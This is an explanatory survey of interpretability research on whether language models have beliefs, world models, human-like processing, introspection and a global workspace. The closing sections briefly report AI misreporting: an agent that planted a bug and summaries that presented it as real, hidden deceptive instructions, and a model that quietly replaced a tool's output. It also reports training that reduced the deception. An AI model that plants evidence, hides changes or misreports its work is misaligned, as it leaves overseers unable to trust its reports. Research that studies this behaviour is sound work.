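Interpretationists care whether a model's choices form a pattern. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, have models choose between pairs of options with graded attributes to see whether the choices reflect a systematic decision structure or the models only imitate reasons. Goldstein and Levinstein also point to coding agents, which make plans, test their work and change course when something fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as believing that a file contains an error and wanting to fix it, although users set its goals, it usually starts each session without memories, and its behaviour depends heavily on its instructions.

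Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that LLMs have beliefs and desires. A small change in a prompt can change what a model does. They suggest that each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs, or that a model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe. Internal evidence could help test the second suggestion. If a model's statements change but its beliefs don't, a reliable truth probe should give the same reading in each conversation.

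They think representationalists will find the question easier to answer, because researchers have so much access to a model's internals and so much left to learn from them. They consider the evidence that LLMs represent the world quite strong, but they think it is still an open question whether LLMs have beliefs and desires. Mendozza and Søgaard claim only that their results support propositional attitudes in LLMs under accounts such as minimal functionalism. An interpretationist could accept all of their measurements and still ask whether the models behave consistently enough to have beliefs.

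## Tests of world models and of human-like processing

Researchers have used internal evidence to test whether a network has a world model and whether it processes information as people do. A world model is an internal representation of whatever produced the training data, such as the board on which a list of moves was played. The best-known evidence for a world model comes from networks that play Othello.

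### A network trained only on moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, one playing black and the other white. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied at the start. Nothing in the input indicated that there was a board, that C4 was next to B4, or that discs had colours.

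After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network only on games that didn't begin with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than their 27 to 29% error on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe with two layers was wrong only 1.7% of the time at its best layer, compared with about 26% on the random network. If the nonlinear probe were flexible enough to compute the board from the moves by itself, it should have done much better on the random network.

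To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because later layers partly restored the original board. If the altered board had N legal moves, they counted the illegal moves among the network's N most probable moves and the legal moves missing from them. A later paper gives an average of 0.12 errors with this method, compared with 2.72 without it. The method also worked for boards that can't occur in a legal game, so the network couldn't have learned the answers from games with those boards.

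### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. The network represents each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, so a black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn.

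Let m be 1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t is 1:

| | Black's turn (t = 1) | White's turn (t = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Current player's disc (m = 1) | Black | White |
| Opponent's disc (m = −1) | White | Black |

No linear probe can classify all four cells correctly from m and t, because they form an XOR pattern, which no single line can separate. A nonlinear probe can multiply m and t, which is probably how Li and colleagues' probe succeeded.

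| Probe | Categories | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Nanda and colleagues also report that a linear probe on a random network was right at most 37% of the time. That is a weak baseline, since always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time on Li and colleagues' data. But the 99.6% is also far above the 71 to 73% that Li and colleagues' linear probes got on their random network.

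Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to change the model's internal board. Instead of making many small adjustments, they added a single "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at every layer. Measured against the legal moves for the altered board, the model's predictions averaged 0.10 errors after they flipped a disc and 0.02 after they erased one, compared with about 2.7 without the change. Adding a vector at every layer is a large disturbance, but disturbance alone is unlikely to produce almost exactly the legal moves for the altered board.

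They could also explain part of how the network tracks the board. Heads in the first layer copy information about which squares players have already used, and this raises a probe's accuracy at detecting empty squares from 76.8% to 98.9%. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe can recover the board even from a one-layer network.

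The network's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. If the network always used the complete board to choose moves, the board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the 30th move, the correct moves often appeared first. Nanda and colleagues suggest the network also has simpler methods for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. It still uses the board there, since after its internal board was changed in 1,000 late positions, its move predictions for the changed board had only 0.112 errors on average.

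The case for a world model is strong in this narrow task because the network represents the board, and changing that representation affects the network's moves in predictable ways.

### Accurate orbits without forces

The Othello experiments tested a network on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) test whether a model applies the same structure when it learns something new. They give a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and examine how it extrapolates. They call this test an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to generalise from limited data in one way rather than another, and "probe" here has a different meaning from the one used so far.

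Two different orders of moves can lead to the same Othello board. If researchers train the network on just a few examples of a new question about boards, it should give the same answer for both orders. If the answers differ, the network is generalising from something other than the board.

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to Othello, lattice problems and planetary orbits. Kepler described the shapes of orbits, and Newton later explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should easily learn to predict the force on a planet. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted planets' movements very accurately but had no inductive bias towards those forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes this as a failure of gravitational forces to emerge in the model's internal representations, and notes that the failure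 persisted in a model the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens.

This test mainly provides behavioural evidence, because it examines outputs after further training. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who infers a world model from accurate predictions. Vafa and colleagues also found that models scoring higher on their test performed better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depend on the same structure, so the test measures something useful.

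The Othello and orbit results are compatible. A network can't reliably choose legal moves without a lot of information about the board, but it can predict a planet's next position by continuing a curve. Training therefore favors representing the board much more strongly than it favors representing a force. "From Kepler to Newton" calls the reason for the failure on orbits unclear and sets out to find it. Its subtitle, *Inductive Biases Guide Learned World Models in Transformers*, suggests that a network's design and training affect the world model it learns.

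### Using a map and making one

Wu (2026) argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that using a representation and acquiring one are separate abilities. A network might apply its world model to every question about Othello and still be unable to learn another game.

Wu imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six locations and the same procedure for finding routes. Both can find the shortest route between any two locations, including routes that the mapmaker never considered. Both then receive reports covering all 15 possible connections in a different network of passages. One system records them in a new map, while the other keeps its old one. No question about the original map, however difficult, would have revealed this difference.

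Learning from a description also differs from learning from examples. In another of Wu's cases, a system can apply any new rule that someone states, such as "trigger or gate, and charge", but can't identify the same rule from labelled examples. The examples contain enough information, but the system has no procedure for extracting the rule from them.

Wu sets out what different findings support:

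| What researchers have established | What they can conclude | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something across different presentations | It can recognise that thing in similar conditions | Learning to recognise new things |
| It applies a rule or structure by a known method | It can handle untested cases that the method covers | Discovering the rule or structure |
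| It repeatedly learns from complete descriptions | It can learn from other such descriptions | Learning from examples |
| It repeatedly learns from sufficient examples | It can learn similar rules this way | Choosing which examples to ask for |
| It keeps what it learned after an interruption | It can do so under the same conditions | Keeping it for longer or in other contexts |

The Othello network belongs in the second row. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng cited it as evidence that LLMs build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. Wu accepts this if it means that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. The experiments don't show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples. Learning to represent the board required an optimiser and 20 million games as well as the network.

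Wu claims only that experiments on the network's use of the board don't settle whether it has these further capacities. The orbit result concerns the second row too, because it tests how far a model applies what it has learned. A model that fails to apply its knowledge of orbits to forces might still be able to learn about some other system.

The second row also shows an advantage of process-level evidence. If researchers know that a system searches an accurate map outwards from the starting point, one step at a time, they can prove, without testing every pair of places, that it will always find the shortest route. Nobody has such a complete account of the Othello network, particularly for late positions, so confidence in its untested moves still depends partly on its past performance.

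### Social world models

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models reuse representations of people's mental states across tasks. It compares theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker intends. For example, someone who says "It's cold in here" may want a window closed. In people, the two abilities rely on partly overlapping brain regions.

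The researchers first tested 48 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Models that did better on one kind of task tended to do better on the other (r = 0.68). Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language tests did. However, larger models tend to do better on most tasks, and the two language tests may not fully account for general ability.

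Another analysis found no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of task after controlling for the model and the type of dataset. The estimated difference was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.74 to 0.67. That range includes large differences in either direction, so the result is weak evidence that the two kinds of task are interchangeable.

To look inside the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues borrowed a method from brain imaging. They compared activations on stories that require theory of mind with activations on closely matched control stories. Some of the first kind are false-belief tests like the one about Maxi's chocolate. For each entry in each layer's output vector, they calculated a t-statistic, which is the difference between the two averages divided by its estimated error. If an entry averages 1.2 on 100 theory-of-mind stories and 0.8 on 100 control stories, with a standard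 deviation of 1 in both, then

$$t = \frac{1.2 - 0.8}{\sqrt{1/100 + 1/100}} \approx 2.8$$

A model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries in each has 131,072 of these statistics, so some will be large by chance, as in the dead salmon's brain. A high value also doesn't show what the model uses the entry for. A causal test is more informative. If the model uses the same mechanism for theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning, disabling the selected entries should damage both, and should damage unrelated tasks much less.

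Tsvilodub and colleagues ran causal experiments and describe their overall results as suggestive evidence for shared mechanisms. This is much weaker than the Othello finding, where researchers could change a single disc and predict the legal moves. The shared components might represent mental states, or they might do something more general, such as tracking which character a question is about.

### Layers as a stand-in for time

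The other cognitive claim is that models process information as people do. A transformer runs the same number of layers on every token, however hard the question, so researchers can't simply time it as psychologists time people. They can examine how its prediction changes from layer to layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, found that earlier layers corresponded better with fast human measures, such as how long readers look at a word. Later layers corresponded better with slower measures, such as the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word.

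Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing*, extended this approach to tasks such as naming capitals and judging arguments. Many of their questions have a tempting wrong answer. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, for instance, but Chicago is much larger. The researchers used the logit lens to read each layer's probabilities for the two answers and calculated the difference between their logarithms:

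$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{right answer}) - \log p_\ell(\text{tempting answer})$$

Here is an invented example with four layers:

| Layer | Springfield | Chicago | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.69 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| 24 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.79 |

The sum of the negative values, −2.08, measures how strongly and across how many layers the model favoured Chicago. The biggest change towards Springfield comes between layers 16 and 24. Another model could reach the same final probabilities without ever favouring Chicago, so these measures contain information that the output lacks. Hu and colleagues calculated similar measures for the model's uncertainty, its confidence in the right answer, and how strongly each layer promoted that answer.

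The revised version of the study, *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, covers 20 open models: two small ones that classify images and 18 language models, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It has six domains, one of which, gender bias, has no human data. The others compare models with people:

| Task | What people did | What researchers measured besides accuracy |
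|---|---|---|
| Recalling 42 capitals | 56 people typed each answer | Response time, keystrokes, backspaces |
| Recognising the same capitals | 41 people chose between two cities | Response time |
| Categorising 19 animals | 108 people moved a mouse to a category | Response time, path and acceleration of the mouse |
| Judging 192 logical arguments | People chose "valid" or "invalid" | Response time |
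| Recognising objects in distorted images | People chose from 16 categories | Response time |

Where the researchers expected people to feel a conflict between answers, the models seemed to favour the wrong answer first and the right one later. Adding one layer-by-layer measure to the models' final-layer measures often improved predictions of the human data.

The first version of the study gives figures for Llama-2 7B. The F values show how strong the evidence is that a measure helps, after taking the final-layer measures into account:

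| Human measure | Layer-by-layer measure that helped most | F |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in recalling capitals | Rank of the right answer, combined across layers | 43.51 |
| Backspaces in recalling capitals | Layer that most promotes the right answer over the tempting one | 21.45 |
| Accuracy in recognising capitals | Layer where the right answer gains most on the tempting one | 25.34 |
| Response time in recognising capitals | Layer that most promotes the right answer over the tempting one | 12.95 |

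These results remained significant after a correction for all 1,010 comparisons in that version, but F values don't show how large the improvement was. The revised version measures effect size with R², the share of variation in the human data that a measure accounts for. It also reports Bayes factors, with a reference line at 3. A Bayes factor of 3 is fairly modest evidence, meaning that the human data are three times as probable with the layer-by-layer measure in the regression as without it.

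Hu and colleagues predicted that a model's confidence in the right answer would matter more when people had to recall the answer, and that its confidence in the right answer relative to the tempting wrong one would matter more when people saw both. The results mostly fitted this prediction, and this difference between recall and recognition is more persuasive than any single figure.

The logit lens can be inaccurate at middle layers, so it may have produced some of the apparent early preference for wrong answers. But the R² values were similar with the tuned lens, for the models that had one. Neither lens shows that later layers use the early preference for "Chicago". To test that, researchers would need to remove the preference and see whether the final answer changes.

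### Why a correlation doesn't show a shared algorithm

Two quite different procedures can find the same problems hard. Suppose one person sorts cards by inserting each into its place among those already sorted, which takes time roughly proportional to n² for n shuffled cards. Another sorts small piles and repeatedly merges them, which takes time proportional to n log₂ n. For piles of 10, 20, 40 and 80 cards, the relative times are:

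| Cards | Inserting | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 33 |
| 20 | 400 | 86 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 213 |
| 80 | 6,400 | 506 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, but only because bigger piles take longer to sort by either method. You could distinguish the methods with a pile that is already in order. Someone inserting cards from the top of the order downwards, checking the nearest card first, could finish in one pass, while someone merging piles would still have to go through every round.

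People hear "Chicago" far more often than "Springfield", and the texts that models learn from also mention Chicago more often. That alone could make the capital of Illinois harder to name than the capital of France for both people and models, whatever steps they take to answer. Hu and colleagues therefore conclude only that similar properties of a question may help or hinder people and transformers.

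Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, describe the general problem in terms of Marr's levels. A model and a person can solve the same problem, and so match at the computational level, while using different algorithms. A comparison also depends on a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which quantity in the model corresponds to which human measure. Hu and colleagues, for example, assume that later layers correspond to later moments in a person's decision. A model's fit to human data can weaken or disappear under a different linking hypothesis.

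Shah and colleagues recommend tests on which rival theories make different predictions, like the pile of cards already in order. They also recommend trying several linking hypotheses, comparing models with simpler statistical baselines, and altering a model's internals to check whether its behaviour changes as the psychological theory predicts. The evidence for human-like processing hasn't met that standard. It shows that layer-by-layer changes in a model help predict human responses, but not whether the underlying steps are alike.

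### Mechanistic chauvinism

A model doesn't have to work like a person to be competent. Rathkopf and Millière use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the attitude that "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds". They mean the mistake of assuming that any substantial difference from human processing shows that a model's method lacks generality, even when the model does as well as people or better.

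Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by a two-route method, unlike the column-by-column method taught in schools. This is good evidence that it doesn't add as schoolchildren do, but little evidence of whether it can add. Rathkopf and Millière think competence depends on how general and flexible a method is. By that standard, a model using an unfamiliar algorithm that reliably handles new sums would be competent, but one using a giant table of stored sums would not, because it couldn't handle new ones.

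Rathkopf and Millière treat human abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as requirements. One could object that human cognition is the proper standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. Rathkopf and Millière agree that researchers have to start from human abilities. But if the definition of an ability included the physical details of a brain, no computer could have it, and no experiment would be needed.

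They also warn that researchers can make the opposite mistake and read too much into a human-like feature that may contribute little to what the network does.

It is fair to expect a model of orbits to represent Newton's forces, because Vafa and colleagues tested how the model generalises to new tasks. An alternative physics that generalised equally well should also support accurate predictions of force. The expectation would be chauvinistic if researchers faulted the model merely for describing motion differently.

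Human assumptions can also mislead researchers about what a network represents. Li and colleagues looked for black and white discs because that is how people usually picture an Othello board. The network instead represented discs as "mine" or "yours", and a simple probe found these categories only when researchers tested for them instead of for colour.

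## Tests of introspection and of a shared workspace

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but its attribution graph showed no carrying. Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce such descriptions whether or not they have access to their own processing. Asking a model about its thoughts therefore can't settle whether it introspects. Researchers also need to know what is happening inside the model, for example by putting something there themselves.

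### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey (2025) took this approach with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey counts a model's description of its own internal state as introspective only if the description meets four criteria.

A model's description of its own internal state is accurate if it is true, and grounded if it depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may say so only because it learned to in training.

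Internality means that the influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. Suppose researchers steer a model towards the sea, and after three sentences it remarks that it seems obsessed with the sea. It could have worked this out by reading what it had written, as anyone else could.

The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that make a model more likely to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then say "love" because of the stimulation. That answer meets the other three criteria, since it is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model need not have represented the fact that it was thinking about love. Lindsey requires the model to represent that fact before or while reporting it, and acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect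 evidence of this.

### Concept injection

To inject the concept of bread, Lindsey first records the model's activation just before it replies to "Tell me about bread", then subtracts the average activation for 100 other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} h_w$$

Lindsey then steers the model with this vector while it answers a different prompt. In that prompt, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" and that half the trials are controls, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. A trial counts as a success only if the model claims to detect something before or at the same time as it names the concept. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers.

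The yes-or-no question tests the fourth criterion. A push towards "bread" doesn't by itself favour "yes" over "no", so another step has to turn the presence of the push into a "yes".

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. No production model gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, so the successes are very unlikely to be lucky guesses. The 20% figure is less precise because Lindsey ran only 50 trials per setting, which means about ten successes, and picking the best of many settings tends to overstate the success rate. Models that had not been post-trained often gave false alarms, and none had an overall success rate higher than its false-alarm rate.

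Lindsey also tested some simpler explanations. One was that an injection makes the model more inclined to say "yes" to anything, but injecting the same vectors didn't produce more "yes" answers to 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Another was that the model claims to detect a thought because that gives it a chance to mention the injected concept, such as bread. When a different prompt let the model talk about any concept it liked after answering "no", Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

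The ability to notice injected concepts depends heavily on the prompt. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model answered "yes" 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without one, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

In a less direct test, the model had to name the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but Lindsey wrote the answer for it, for example "bread" after a sentence about a crooked painting. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word, and invented a reason. Injecting the vector after the forced answer had no similar effect. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier activations. Its claim to have meant the word was therefore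 based on an internal state, but it was wrong about where the word had come from.

This test worked best at a layer just over halfway through Opus 4.1, whereas the detection test worked best about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that the model probably has several narrow mechanisms instead of a general ability to inspect itself.

### How an injected state reaches the report

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for those mechanisms in three open models. They replaced the conversation with a multiple-choice test. Each prompt lists ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The prompt text is the same wherever the concept is injected, and only the first token of the answer counts, so the model can't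 find the injection by reading its own output, and no other model has to grade the answers.

| Model | Task | Success rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Detect and name a concept | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Qwen3-4B | Find the affected word among ten | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Find the affected word among ten | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Find the affected word among ten | 66% | 12% |

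The open models' scores are not better than Claude's in any useful sense, because their task never required them to name the concept, and Zou and colleagues used only concepts from the 300 that had worked best in an earlier screening of each model's English vocabulary. The scores are also averages over six ways of labelling the words. With one of these, digits in shuffled order, Llama gave false alarms on 87% of the prompts without an injection.

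The researchers found two groups of attention heads. The first group, which they call gate heads, consists of 32 heads in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports any position. When the researchers set these heads to the values they would have had without the injection, the model mostly answers "none", even if later heads still carry the location. The second group consists of one or two router heads in a later layer, which help select the position and attend to the token just after the affected word.

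To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues copied outputs from two other runs into a run with no injection. The gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one word, such as word 3, and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at another, such as word 7. The models named the router heads' word on 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word on only 3 to 5%.

The models locate some concepts more easily than others, mostly because of how the gate heads read them. In the first step of attention, the main change an easy concept made to the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as a hard concept's, but the heads' queries responded to it 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly.

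Zou and colleagues discuss earlier work by Macar and colleagues, who reported a similar two-stage process in which early features suppress later ones that produce a default "no". Macar and colleagues used a different method, transcoders, so the agreement makes it less likely that either result is an artifact of its method.

### Is it only anomaly detection?

A model might detect unusual activations as a smoke alarm detects smoke, without representing anything about itself. Training might have connected the detector's output to words like "yes, I notice something". Lindsey suggests anomaly detection as one possible explanation of the results. Zou and colleagues report that Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, in *Can LLMs introspect?* (2026), argue that the behaviour is consistent with generic anomaly detection and ask for evidence of a separate second-order process. Hahami and colleagues (2025) found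 that yes-or-no tests partly measure a general shift towards "yes", although a harder test with ten sentences did not have this problem.

Zou and colleagues tested the simplest version of the anomaly explanation, which is that the models respond to any large disturbance. If so, random vectors should work as well as concept vectors of the same length.

| Model | Correct location, random vectors | Any position reported, random vectors | Any position reported, no injection |
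|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

The random vectors had no effect, which rules out a detector that responds to size alone, but not one that responds to unusual activity in directions the model normally uses. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 to any given direction, so such a detector would hardly register it. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers had selected the concepts for high accuracy but hadn't selected the random vectors. Random vectors did sometimes work in Claude Opus 4.1, which reported an injected thought on 9 of 100 trials at a high strength, although nobody knows what those vectors represent in the model, if anything.

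Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection and introspection are compatible. On their reading of Lindsey's criteria, detecting a change in one's own activations is a form of introspective access if the report is grounded and internal and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. They cite the gate heads as evidence for the last condition, since the model can have the location available and still not report it.

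That evidence would be stronger if the gate heads were specific to internal states. They may instead help the models choose between "none" and a label in any multiple-choice question. Researchers could test this by disabling the same heads while the models look for a misspelled word among ten, with "none" as an option. When Zou and colleagues swapped words in the text without injecting anything, the models rarely pointed to the new word, but the models had not been told to look for odd words.

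The injections are also very unlike normal use. In the open models, the injected vector was three to six times as long as the original activation and was added at one of the first four layers. So the experiments give good evidence that some models can report some changes to their activations without reading their own output, but much weaker evidence that these models represent themselves as having a thought or notice states that arise without an injection.

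### Global workspace theory and the Jacobian lens

Other researchers study the states a model produces by itself and test which of them it can report and reason with. This work draws on global workspace theory, an influential but disputed neuroscientific account of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel and mostly in isolation. A few results at a time enter a shared workspace, where many other processes can use them. For example, people keep their balance without knowing how, but someone who notices rain can mention it, look for an umbrella or cancel a picnic.

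In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported that Anthropic's Claude models have something that works in a similar way. Their method for finding it, the Jacobian lens, corrects a weakness of the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer. The new lens first converts the activation with a matrix:

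$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual vector after layer ℓ at position t. The fraction is a grid of numbers, each measuring how much one entry of the final vector, at the same position or a later one, would change if one entry of $h_{\ell,t}$ changed slightly. Averaging these grids over positions and 1,000 prompts keeps the effects that an activation tends to have in any context and shrinks those that depend on one prompt. As in the logit lens, $W_U$ then converts the result into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, at that position or later.

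In the earlier toy model, with rows (1, 0) for "95" and (0.8, 0.6) for "94", the logit lens read the vector (1, 2) as "94". Suppose the average effect of the later layers is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now "95" scores 2 and "94" scores 1, so the two lenses disagree about what the vector represents.

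Each word has its own direction at each layer, given by its row of $W_U J_\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of its variation.

### Five tests of a workspace

The researchers also used the word directions to change what a model represents. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's coordinates for "spider" and "ant" and changed nothing else, the model answered "6". If those two directions were the first two axes of a three-entry activation, the swap would turn (5, 1, 2) into (1, 5, 2).

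This was part of a series of tests of five properties that people's conscious thoughts are supposed to have:

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reportability | The model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and names it; researchers swap the item's direction for another's | The new item reaches the model's top five answers in 88% of trials |
| Control | The model copies a sentence while thinking about something else, such as citrus fruits | The concept almost never tops the lens without an instruction, and often does with one |
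| Reasoning | Researchers swap the unstated middle step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changes to match in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Flexible use | The same swap, such as China for France, in questions about capitals, languages and continents | 76 of 192 answers change to match, or 101 at double strength |
| Selectivity | Researchers swap Spanish for French in tasks based on a Spanish passage | The model calls the passage French, but still continues it in Spanish |

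The first result is partly guaranteed, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's output. To test whether the J-space has a special role, they built concept vectors without the lens, using Lindsey's method, and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new item in the top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder at equal strength. When they stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space in later layers, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

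In the spider example, swapping the animals took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers. This is good evidence that the model first works out the animal and then uses it. If the animal swap had worked only because the direction for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The experiment resembles the Dallas one, in which activating "California" features produced "Sacramento", but it used a simpler tool and far more examples.

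Control is imperfect. Telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept appear more often than giving no instruction did, much as people told not to think about a white bear tend to think about one.

In one test of selectivity, the model read lines of text that all broke at about the same width. When it continued the text, it broke the next line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When it had to say how long a line was, numbers did appear. Changing every number in the forties to one in the sixties changed the answer from "46" to "65" but did not affect where the model broke its lines. The model evidently had the line length available for both tasks but used the J-space only when it had to report the length.

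Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active word directions at each position, across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores for judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Performance on maths problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

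### A prediction about training

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks and asked it to reflect. They trained the model only on these reflections, which applied ethical principles to the task, and then tested it without interruptions.

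In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. Summaries were scored from 0 for a full confession to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, such as "honestly", raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model. On a second test, about hidden deceptive instructions, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing a similar set of words reversed only part of that drop.

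This is valuable support, because few theories of how a model works lead to a new training method. But training on honest reflections might make a model more honest for many reasons, and a model may need words like "honestly" to confess regardless of why it confesses.

### Differences from a brain's workspace

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack hidden in a text that a model reads, shows up as two separate words. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the model quietly replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value, and the lens showed "hiding" before the wrong output had arrived. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private, though the word could also look like a sign of a plan to deceive. Natural-language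 autoencoders can express such relations, but they may also describe relations that don't exist.

The lens can detect only words. The researchers suggest that a model's workspace may really be verbal, because the model can produce only words, but they accept that the workspace may have parts the lens can't detect.

Nobody can yet say in advance which tasks will need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that don't need it automatic, and suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't need the J-space. Under that definition, automatic tasks would bypass the workspace whatever the experiments found. The line-length result is more persuasive because people would probably have guessed beforehand that breaking a line is more automatic than reporting its length.

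In the brain, the workspace is thought to broadcast its contents through recurrent connections, which carry signals back to earlier stages and can sustain a thought. A transformer has no such loops while it computes a token. Gurnee and colleagues did find that later layers amplify the word directions about ten times as strongly as random directions, and that some attention heads specialise in copying the word directions to later positions. When they disabled the top 1% of these heads, the rate at which the model named injected concepts fell from 54% to 9%. But this broadcast only moves forward, through the layers and along the text, unless the model generates text and then processes it as input.

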